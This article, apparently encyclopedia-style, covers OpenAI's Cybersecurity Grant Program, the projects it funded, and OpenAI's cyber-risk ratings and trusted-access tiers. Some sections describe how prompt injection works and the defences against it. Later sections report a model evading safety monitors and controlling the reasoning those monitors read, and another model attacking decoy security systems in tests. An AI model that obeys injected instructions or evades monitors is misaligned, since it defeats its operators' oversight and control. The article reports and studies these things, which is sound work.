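# OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program

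## What the program offered in 2023 and how it chose projects

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program supports outside work on using artificial intelligence to defend computer systems. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, launched it on 1 June 2023 with $1 million to give out as cash or free use of its models. University laboratories, companies and at least one individual have received grants. By March 2025 the company had funded 28 projects. In February 2026 it committed $10 million in free model use, which it announced in *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

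The program began while OpenAI was having security problems. A flaw in ChatGPT had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, Italy had briefly banned the service, and OpenAI had opened a bug bounty, which then paid outsiders up to $20,000 for reporting flaws in its systems. *OpenAI Will Award $1M for Generative AI Cybersecurity Programs* (2023), a report on the news site Voicebot, gives this background and adds that the fund was OpenAI's second $1 million grant program in less than a month, after one on democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Unlike the bounty, the new grants were not limited to protecting OpenAI's own products.

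### The problem and the three aims

A defender is a person or organisation that protects computer systems, and an attacker is one that tries to break into or damage them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working way of using it, and a patch is a software change that removes the flaw. According to an old saying, defenders must be right every time and attackers only once. For example, if an organisation has 1,000 machines, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of having no open vulnerability, the chance that none of them has one is about 37%. An attacker who can try every machine will therefore usually find a way in.

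OpenAI quoted the saying in its launch announcement and partly agreed with it, accepting that attackers face fewer constraints and can be more flexible. But it argued that defenders have a more valuable advantage, the ability to coordinate towards the shared goal of keeping people safe. This argument has some merit, since one team can write a patch that protects every user of a program, and a warning from one victim can spare the next. However, OpenAI gave no evidence that coordination is worth more than flexibility, and criminals also share tools and sell one another access.

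The program had three stated aims. The first was to "empower defenders", meaning that the newest AI capabilities should benefit them "first and most". A model sold to the public does not by itself favour attackers or defenders, so reserving money for defenders was one of the few ways OpenAI could give them an advantage.

The second aim was to find ways to measure what AI models can do in cybersecurity. Voicebot interpreted this as measuring how secure a model is, but Naraine's *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program*, in the trade publication SecurityWeek, described the aim as OpenAI did. Researchers often measure these capabilities with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a person or a model has to find a hidden target by breaking into a closed practice environment. Because this puts nobody else's systems at risk, researchers can count how many challenges a model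 solves and compare it with other models or with people.

The third aim, to "elevate discourse", meant encouraging careful discussion of AI and cybersecurity. It is the vaguest of the three, and OpenAI did not say how to tell whether it had succeeded.

OpenAI also put forward sixteen project ideas. They fall into four rough groups:

- Six deal with software before an attack: finding security flaws in source code, patching them automatically, deciding which patches to install first, helping developers build secure software from the start, moving code to memory-safe languages (which rule out a whole class of programming errors), and drawing up threat models, which set out who might attack a system and how.
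- Six deal with attacks under way or just past. An example is incident triage, the sorting of alerts by urgency. The others are spotting social engineering (the tricking of people rather than machines), examining networks and devices for traces of an intruder, recognising malicious software, producing threat intelligence for a particular organisation, and building honeypots.
- Two deal with rules and habits, such as comparing an organisation's security controls with the standards it has to meet. The other is helping ordinary users adopt good practice.
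- Two deal with what defensive AI needs in order to work: labelled data from defenders, for training defensive agents, and confidential computing on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, which keeps data hidden while a chip is working on it.

Honeypots reverse the old saying that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. A honeypot is a decoy that no honest user has reason to touch, so an attacker who touches it even once reveals the attack.

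The sixteen ideas were suggestions, and applicants could propose others. None of the sixteen addressed the second aim, measurement, and only confidential computing concerned the protection of AI systems themselves. OpenAI later funded work on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a language model reads so that the model follows them.

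### What an applicant agreed to

In its announcement, OpenAI offered money in increments of $10,000, so the fund could pay for at most 100 minimum-size grants. Small grants let a funder back many ideas and risk little on each. They also suit short experiments better than sustained research, since $10,000 is far less than a security researcher earns in a year.

The program offered support as cash, API credits or an equivalent. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers, and API credits are prepaid use of it. For a team whose main expense is running a model over large amounts of code, credits are nearly as good as money, and they probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. BetaKit's *CoGuard received funding from OpenAI’s Cybersecurity Grant Program* reports that CoGuard, a company that works on unsafe software settings, used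 its grant for research with OpenAI's API. But credits can't pay salaries, and they steer research towards one supplier's models. A team that wants to test whether a rival's model or a small free one would work better needs other funding for the comparison.

OpenAI accepted applications on a rolling basis, with no closing date. New models appear every few months, and this way applicants did not have to wait a year while their proposals went out of date. But under a rolling system reviewers never see the competing proposals together, so their standard can drift and the money can run out before a good proposal arrives. OpenAI said it preferred practical tools, methods and processes, and projects with a clear plan to share their results. Outsiders cannot check why one project won and another lost, because OpenAI published no scoring scheme and named no reviewers, and its *Cybersecurity Grant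 Program terms* (2023) leave acceptance to the company's sole discretion.

OpenAI excluded offensive-security projects "at this time". The exclusion makes sense for a company that sells AI models, which would not want to have funded a new way of breaking into hospitals. But the rule is hard to apply because much of security is dual use, meaning that the same capability serves attack and defence. A program that finds vulnerabilities in source code, for example, helps attackers as well as developers. A strict reading would exclude work that defenders need, while a loose one could admit attack research labelled as defensive. In practice OpenAI did not read the rule very strictly. *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) lists among the grantees a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working on automated red-teaming, in which a friendly team tests a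 defence by simulating an attack. OpenAI seems to have given more weight to a project's purpose than to its technique, but it has not published a rule to that effect.

All projects also had to aim at "maximal public benefit and sharing". This follows from the argument about coordination, since a tool kept inside one company helps only that company. But publishing a tool also makes it available to attackers, and a firm that sells security products may have good reason not to apply. The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only what applicants intend. The program terms, which one clause makes the entire agreement between OpenAI and the applicant, contain no release date and no duty to report results.

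The other terms dealt mostly with control of the money and with legal risk. Grantees could spend a grant only on the approved project and related activities, so a team whose research took an unexpected turn might be left with API credits it could not properly use. Grantees also could not transfer, exchange or sell the credits or redeem them for cash. Applicants had to disclose earlier research and current projects related to the proposal, including university programs and outside funding, which helps a funder see whether it is paying for work that someone else has already funded. The terms did not require OpenAI to disclose its own work in the same area.

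The program's terms excluded nationals and residents of countries under a US embargo, although the announcement referred to defenders "across the globe".

Applicants kept the intellectual property in their proposals, but OpenAI told them not to send anything confidential, explaining that the program was for research intended for release. In a later version of the form, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, applicants acknowledge that OpenAI may already have, or may later develop, similar or even identical ideas, and that nothing stops the company from developing or funding such projects independently. Some clause of this kind is hard to avoid. OpenAI's own security staff are likely to be working on many of the same problems, and without the clause any rejected applicant could accuse the company of theft. Applicants are still in a weak position, since owning the text of a proposal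 gives them little control over the idea in it. A careful applicant might hold back the best part, and the reviewers would then be judging a poorer proposal than the team could have written.

### What OpenAI could gain

OpenAI also stands to benefit from the grants, and the application form is fairly open about this. The form asks applicants who have seen AI models fall short in security work to "show us the data that highlights those gaps". It also asks which models a team wants to use and whether the project will create new datasets, and it invites people to share existing datasets that contain no confidential or personal information. OpenAI can use records of failure to decide what to work on next, and labelled examples from working defenders are hard to get by other means. The first of the sixteen ideas in 2023 was to collect such examples.

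OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) credits the program with "critical insights" into prompt injection, secure code generation and autonomous defence. The post also describes partnerships, separate from the grant program, with experts who supply examples of security reasoning for training OpenAI's models. OpenAI has not said whether it trained any model on a grantee's data. The company also gains publicity, since the terms allow it to use grantees' names and project descriptions in its promotional material. Researchers who build their tools on free credits may become paying customers when the credits run out.

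This need not harm the public, because a model that finds more vulnerabilities also helps other defenders. But it gives OpenAI a reason to prefer projects that improve its own models over equally good ones that don't. Because OpenAI chooses projects at its sole discretion, outsiders could not tell if it had done so.

### How many applied and how many received money

By June 2024, a year after the launch, OpenAI had received over 600 applications. By March 2025 it had reviewed over a thousand and funded 28 projects, a funding rate of less than 2.8%. In the later application form, OpenAI refers to "thousands" of applications in previous rounds, which would make the rate even lower, but the form is undated and may count applications received after March 2025.

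The low acceptance rate does not by itself show that OpenAI was strict, because the budget also limited the number of grants. With $1 million and a minimum grant of $10,000, it could have funded at most 100 of a thousand applicants. It funded 28 projects, perhaps because it made larger awards, left part of the fund unspent, or found few proposals good enough. The published figures are consistent with all three explanations.

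OpenAI did not give award sizes in its 2024 and 2025 updates. If it had spent exactly $1 million on the 28 projects, the average grant would have been about $35,700. If every grant had been the $10,000 minimum, the total would have been $280,000. Both calculations are hypothetical and don't show what any grantee received.

The 2023 and 2024 tax returns of the nonprofit that governs OpenAI list no grants labelled as cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 itemises $2,641,712 in grants, several of which went to the program on democratic rule-setting, mostly at $100,000 to $110,000 each. The 2024 return lists 22 grants that add up to the full $7,610,333 paid that year. Fourteen of them are for "Superalignment", OpenAI's name for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The security grants most likely came from the operating company,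 OpenAI OpCo, LLC, whose address the program terms give for legal notices, or consisted largely of credits.

In *OpenAI Launches Cybersecurity Grant Program As It Warns of “Risk Of Extinction”*, Adams (2023) called the fund "arguably meager" for a company that projected $1 billion in revenue by 2024, and expected some people to see it as a token gesture. The fund equaled 0.1% of that projection. It was also small compared with OpenAI's other giving, which totaled over $15 million in grants and API credits that year, according to the nonprofit's 2023 return.

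OpenAI says in its application form that a small, well-executed project tends to achieve more than a big one that is "spread thin". That may well be true of security research, where two people with a good idea can build a useful tool in a few months. But Adams was writing about the size of the fund, not of each project. If small projects do the most good, OpenAI had reason to fund more than 28 of the over one thousand applications it received, unless most of them were poor. It has published nothing about the quality of those it turned down.

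## What the funded projects set out to do and what they found

In June 2024 OpenAI named eight grant recipients: five university groups, two companies and one individual. Three work on securing AI systems, and the other five on using AI for defence. OpenAI's March 2025 update named no others, so at least 20 of the 28 projects have no public description from the company. The eight are probably not typical of the 28, because OpenAI chose them as highlights and is unlikely to have chosen a failure. Gooding (2026) reports in *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* that the security firm Socket received credits in the 2026 round.

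It is also hard to tell which results the grants paid for. A university laboratory usually has several funders and projects at once, and researchers acknowledge their funders at the end of a paper without saying who paid for what. OpenAI's money may have freed other money for a paper that never mentions OpenAI. These acknowledgements are still the best public evidence of what a grant supported.

### Prompt injection at Berkeley

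David Wagner's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, works on defences against prompt injection. For example, if an employer uses a language model to score job applications from 1 to 10, an applicant may get the top score by adding a line in tiny print that tells the model to disregard its instructions and print 10.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace prompt injection to an old design error, sending commands and data through the same channel. Early telephone networks had this flaw. A 2600 Hz tone signalled to the exchange that a caller had hung up, and because the tone travelled on the voice line, people could get free calls by playing it into the handset. Engineers eventually fixed this by separating the signals from the voices, and *StruQ* similarly separates commands from data in the input to language models.

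StruQ has two parts. One is an ordinary program that prepares the model's input. It takes the developer's instruction and the outside data separately and joins them with reserved markers, which the model receives as symbols distinct from all ordinary text. The program also deletes any copies of these markers from the data, repeatedly until none remain, so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary.

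The other part is training, because the boundary alone does not stop a model from following instructions in the data. The Berkeley team started with a standard set of examples, each with an instruction, a good answer, and often some data. They left half unchanged. In the other half, wherever there was data, they added to it an instruction from another example, sometimes after a fake answer to the first. The correct answer still responded only to the original instruction, so a model could match it only by following the instruction in the proper place and treating the other one as data.

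The team tested StruQ on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. In most of the tests they tried to make the model print the word "Hacked" while it was working on one of 208 other tasks. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Type of attack | Llama, undefended | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
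| Fake answer, then a new instruction | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Text written by a second language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised using the model's internal workings | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The defence had little effect on the models' usefulness. When a judge compared their answers with those of a reference model, Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%. But the strongest attack still worked more than half the time. It needs full access to the model and about 256,000 queries per attempt, so it is impractical against most closed commercial models but can be used against open ones. StruQ also doesn't suit chatbots, because users would have to mark which parts of their messages are instructions. Chen and colleagues thank OpenAI as one of nine funders but don't name the grant program.

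A follow-up by Berkeley and Meta changed the training. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, point out that StruQ's training contains the right answer but never the wrong one. A language model can produce so many different answers that making one of them likelier does little to make a particular other one less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on both: the answer *g* to the real instruction and the answer *b* to the injected one. StruQ's training minimises −log p(*g*), where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. SecAlign's minimises

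−log σ( β log [p(*g*) / p₀(*g*)] − β log [p(*b*) / p₀(*b*)] )

where p₀ is the probability before this training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. The quantity falls as *g* gains probability relative to *b*, and the comparison with p₀ limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because both answers come from existing examples.

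The team compared the two defences on newer versions of Mistral and Llama that had already been trained to follow instructions. The strongest attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against the undefended models, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. On a separate benchmark of about 9,100 tasks, StruQ blocked more attacks than SecAlign but reduced the quality of the model's answers to the real tasks much more. Compared with the undefended model's answers, StruQ's scored 18.9% and SecAlign's 46.6%, where 50% would mean no loss. Attacks on SecAlign succeeded more often when the injected text was at the start of the data (11.0%) than at the end (6.5%), where it had been during training.

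The SecAlign team wrote that their defence could not give complete security and should be one layer among several, but also that it generalised well to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks". That claim proved too optimistic when attacks tested in *May I have your Attention?* (2025) weakened both StruQ and SecAlign. The Berkeley and Meta researchers have meanwhile used an improved SecAlign to build an open model with 70 billion parameters and a built-in defence.

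SecAlign's acknowledgements list Meta, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM, but not OpenAI. Although SecAlign builds on StruQ, which OpenAI helped to fund, there is not enough evidence to credit SecAlign's results to the grant. There is also not enough evidence to credit the grant for OpenAI's own defence, the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI published it some months after the first version of StruQ and used it in the model GPT-4o mini, and Chen and colleagues regard it as a generalisation of their idea. The grantees may have influenced OpenAI, but other groups were working on similar defences at the same time.

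### Private data at Dartmouth and Mithril

A model trained on private photographs can retain enough about them for an attacker to rebuild recognisable faces. Defences against this usually make the model less accurate or slower to train. According to OpenAI, Adam Breuer's laboratory at Dartmouth College wanted to develop defences that avoid both problems.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, thank the "OpenAI CYBERSECURITY GRANT". They tested nine defences, along with three models trained with common general-purpose methods and one undefended model, always assuming that the attacker had full access to the model. Published evaluations often use the same fixed attack on every defence. When the team adapted the attacks, the success rate on one set of faces rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against a defence called NegLS, and from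 40.1% to 87.3% against another called Trap-MID. The success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 82.3% to 96.9%.

The scoring was also unreliable. Researchers usually count a rebuilt face as a success if a separate recognition program identifies the right person. For one model, the standard program identified the right person in 43.0% of the rebuilt images, while a program trained to rely on more visible features did so in 90.1% of the same images.

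The tests also help show how leakage relates to robustness, a model's resistance to small input changes meant to fool it. Earlier work had found that, among models using three kinds of defence, the more robust ones leaked more. Newer defences seemed not to follow this pattern, but many of them deviated less from it under the stronger tests. Under those tests, a formula fitted only to the earlier defences predicted leakage across the wider group with a fit of 0.740, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.317 under the standard tests.

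Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can avoid this trade-off. The 2024 project description mentioned only accuracy and efficiency, so a defence could meet that goal and still leave a model easier to fool. The results are for face-recognition models, and language models may behave differently. The laboratory set out to build better defences, but in this paper it produced a better way to test them. That may be more useful for now, because anyone who relied on the old tests could have chosen a defence that barely works.

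Mithril Security, one of the two companies among the eight, worked on a way to keep an AI provider's staff from reading what customers send. It built a trial system that runs AI models on GPUs inside secure enclaves, areas of a computer that even its administrators cannot look into. The system uses Trusted Platform Modules, chips that keep a signed record of the software a machine has loaded, which customers can check remotely. A hospital could then send patient records to an outside model without showing them to the company that runs it.

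Mithril published its tools and a paper on the architecture, in line with the program's preference for sharing. Customers of such a system must still trust the hardware maker, and an enclave doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the injected text enters the enclave with the data.

### Finding vulnerabilities at Boston University

Saad Ullah, Gianluca Stringhini and Ayse Coskun of Boston University received support to improve language models' ability to find and fix vulnerabilities in code. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the models of the time could find vulnerabilities. The study fits OpenAI's original aim of measuring capabilities, but its acknowledgements name the Red Hat Collaboratory and the National Science Foundation, not OpenAI.

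The team built SecLLMHolmes, an automatic test that uses 228 pieces of code covering eight dangerous kinds of flaw. They wrote 48 pieces, took 30 from real projects, and made the other 150 by altering code in ways that should not mislead an expert, such as renaming a function or adding blank space. The handwritten and real pieces came in pairs, one with the flaw and one with the patch, so the test could detect a tool that finds every flaw simply by calling all code vulnerable. The real flaws all became public in 2023, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

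In October 2023 the team tested eight models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2, on these cases using 17 prompts. They also checked each model's explanation against one written by a person. In one case, a program replaces certain characters with longer codes and reserves four spaces in memory for each character. The code for an ampersand takes five, so a text full of ampersands overflows the reserved memory. One of the Google models first classified this program as vulnerable, but for the wrong reason, and on a later run of the same question classified it as safe.

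GPT-4 did best. With the most helpful prompts, it judged 43 of the 48 handwritten pieces of code correctly, or about 90%. With the plainest question, it got 27 right, compared with an average of 24 for guessing. Changing names and adding library functions led GPT-4 to wrong answers in 17% of cases and PaLM 2 in 26%. Every model tested gave wrong answers on several of the real cases, and the models often reported a flaw that a patch had already removed.

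Even at 90% accuracy, false alarms of this kind can outnumber real ones. If 10 of a program's 1,000 functions were vulnerable, a tool that was right about 90% of both the vulnerable and the safe functions would find nine of the ten flaws but also raise 99 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve would be real.

These results describe the models of 2023, and later models improved, as the "yet" in the title suggested they might. By March 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models had found vulnerabilities in open-source software. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), a later project led from Boston, used a group of AI agents to reproduce 428 of 841 publicly known vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $2.77. Reproducing a vulnerability means setting up the affected software and demonstrating that the flaw works. The agents did well on software libraries and poorly on desktop and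 mobile programs.

The 2025 success rate of 51% is not comparable with GPT-4's 90%, because the 2025 agents started from a report of a known flaw and had a harder task. Their approach still helps with the false alarms seen in 2023, since a flaw that an agent can demonstrate is much less likely to be imaginary. The acknowledgements include thanks to four OpenAI employees for discussions and guidance, but no mention of a grant.

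The developers concede that the same system could help attackers. They released it anyway, arguing that defenders need working examples to test their tools. They used only vulnerabilities that already had a public patch, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because many organisations install patches late.

### Red-teaming at MIT

Stephen Moskal, Erik Hemberg and Una-May O'Reilly of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received a grant for work even closer to offensive security. They were exploring how a language model could carry out red-teaming in a loop of planning, acting and reporting, and how well AI agents do in capture-the-flag challenges. Yet The Decoder's *OpenAI is launching a $1M Cybersecurity Grant Program* had reported at the launch that the program would not consider offensive projects.

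The capture-the-flag work is easy to reconcile with this rule, because it serves the program's aim of measuring what AI models can do.

Automated red-teaming is a harder case. Many hospitals and town councils cannot afford skilled testers and would benefit from a cheap automated substitute. The system owner's consent separates such a test from a crime, but software that can attack a system with consent can usually attack one without it. The program's preference for public sharing adds to the problem. A funder could ask a team to publish its findings but give the tool only to vetted testers. OpenAI's project description mentions no such condition. It also includes no results, so outsiders cannot weigh how much the work helped defenders against how much it might help attackers.

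### Autonomous defence at Santa Cruz

Alvaro Cardenas's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, studies agents that respond to an intruder without waiting for a person. Most are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many rounds in a simulated network and gradually comes to favour the actions that score best. Training takes a lot of resources, and the finished agent often cannot explain its choices or work well on a different network. The group planned to compare these agents with language models and study how the two could work together.

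In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison in CAGE 4, a simulation where five agents defend a network against an attacker while ordinary users try to work. The defenders lose points whenever the users cannot work, even if that is because a defender took a machine offline to repair it. Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can send the others eight bits per step. The team used five bits to show which defenders' areas suspicious activity was coming from, two to show how badly the sender's own area was compromised, and one to show whether the sender was busy.

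The agents trained by reinforcement learning scored better than a team running on GPT-4o mini. Excluding training time, they were also about 104 times faster, averaging 45 seconds compared with 78 minutes for the language models. Speed matters because an intruder can do a lot of damage while a defender is choosing its next step.

The scores are less conclusive than the timings. The reinforcement-learning agents had trained for this simulation, while the researchers did not tell the language models about the score because they wanted to see how the models would act in a realistic incident. Each experiment also covered only two episodes of 500 steps.

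One clear advantage of the language models was that they gave a reason for every action, which a person could check. The reasons also exposed misunderstandings. A model interpreted the action "Remove" as disconnecting a machine until the researchers specified that it meant deleting malicious processes.

Castro and colleagues also tried mixed teams of one language model and four trained agents. Of the models they tested in that role, o3-mini lost the fewest points but was the slowest. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), which OpenAI has not listed among the program's results, combines the two methods differently. A language model helps design the scoring, and reinforcement learning then uses that scoring to train the agent. The slow language model runs before any attack begins, so the defender can still react quickly.

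### Software settings and training for investigators

The remaining two grantees had more practical aims. CoGuard, whose co-founder Albert Heinle led the work, used AI to look for unsafe software settings, such as a database that anyone on the internet can open without a password. Existing tools check settings against fixed rules, which go out of date as the software changes, and OpenAI expected AI to help keep the checks current. But fixed rules give the same answer every time, whereas the models in the Boston tests often did not. It may therefore be safer for a model to propose new rules for a person to approve than to judge each setting itself. OpenAI gave no figures for how many faults CoGuard's method found or missed.

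Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, the only individual among the eight, created a workshop on using AI with open-source intelligence (information gathered from public sources) and a starter kit on AI security. The materials teach the basics of language models and offer free tools to students, journalists, investigators and security staff. Bernadett-Shapiro focused particularly on people who investigate international atrocity crimes and on intelligence students at Johns Hopkins University. OpenAI did not report how many people took part or whether their work improved.

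## How OpenAI rates cyber risk and decides who gets access

Most of the grantees' published research used models that anyone could buy or download. By 2026 OpenAI had models that could break into well-protected systems. To meet its 2023 aim that defenders should benefit first, it had to decide who could use these models at full strength. OpenAI now rates how dangerous a new model could be and gives verified defenders capabilities that it withholds from the public.

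### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the rules for rating cyber risk. It deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A ransomware attack on a single hospital would normally fall far below that threshold. Cybersecurity is one of the areas the company tracks, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

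OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by running whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Roughly, a Critical model makes unprecedented attacks possible, whereas a High model lets attackers do far more of what they already do.

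OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and must protect the model from theft during development. Large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. A model that could escape its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) or get past monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

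In its 2025 framework, OpenAI left that specification for later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, noted this gap and expressed moderate worry about the cyber thresholds. The worry is reasonable because the boundary between the two levels depends on words such as "reasonably" and "many", which OpenAI did not quantify.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

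### The ratings from 2025 to 2026

On OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would plan and test as though each new model could reach a High level of cybersecurity capability. This was sensible because safeguards take time to build and the score had nearly tripled in three months. OpenAI also announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced defenders to advise it on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse.

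OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). This was evidently GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released that month, which the company called its most capable yet in cybersecurity. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

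By then the capture-the-flag challenges had become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI retired them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on harder tests, including some by Irregular, an outside security laboratory:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four tries | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
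| Sandbox Bench | Break software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. OpenAI suspects this score was inflated because Astra remembered flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled another from 2024, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 flaws that became public after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

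The most direct evidence for the Critical rating comes from tests on widely used products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), along with standard research tools and the goal of breaking in. They supervised the work for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

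Irregular's results were less dramatic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on FrontierCyber's hard challenges rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved any in Elite, the most difficult class. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts reported success against two hardened products, whereas the definition of Critical refers to many. But tests set only a lower limit on what a model can do, and rating a model too low could do much more harm than rating it too high. OpenAI was probably right to treat Astra as Critical, even if the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

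In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. From 7 August it also paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Smaller-scale training continued, and on 28 August OpenAI resumed a large training run it had held back.

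OpenAI can argue that this was the halt the framework required, because it had specified the necessary safeguards and continued only the work that met them. However, it wrote those requirements itself, judged that Astra met them and released the model within four weeks. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still planning the revision on 18 August 2026, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Outsiders therefore had no Critical standard, published in advance, to check the release against.

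When Astra uses tools inside OpenAI, automatic detectors check its activity and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough systems. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack decoys in the surrounding security systems when a task was very hard or impossible. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI cautions that a model's not failing in tests does not prove that it will be reliable elsewhere. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the monitors read, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

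### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

For ordinary users, OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and runs separate classifiers, programs that look for signs of suspicious activity. Neither safeguard can determine a user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer may type in order to patch a program, or an attacker may type after pasting in code that thousands of hospitals use. The best answer to both is the same list of flaws, so a model can't help the developer without risking helping the attacker.

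OpenAI judges the person as well as the request. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which began as a pilot in February 2026, people who want to do higher-risk security work must verify their identity. At launch, teams that needed even more capable or permissive models could apply to an invitation-only program. OpenAI prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating or spreading malicious software, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

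OpenAI's action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) describes several tiers of access, for users ranging from people securing their own code to organisations that protect many others. The checks become stricter as the models become more powerful. Users at the higher tiers have to make legal declarations about their work, meet basic security standards and accept monitoring. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can lower their usage limits, move them to a lower tier or remove their access.

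An identity check can't show who owns the code a user asks about or what the user will do with the answer. Someone who steals an approved account also gains its privileges. To make such thefts harder, OpenAI has required individual users of Daybreak, its wider set of cyber defence tools and partnerships, to log in with a physical security key since 1 September 2026. It relies on monitoring and legal declarations to guard against dishonest users. A criminal using a false identity has no good reason to respect those declarations, unlike a security firm with a reputation to lose.

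In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. At launch, Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to intrusions. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI trains specially for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated High. According to OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*, Red involves additional checks.

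Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that the leading models frequently refused many defenders' requests. The change responded to this problem, but Blue solves only part of it. On a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploits or bypassing a login, Sol completed 1.5% with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. Removing the outer filters made little difference because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

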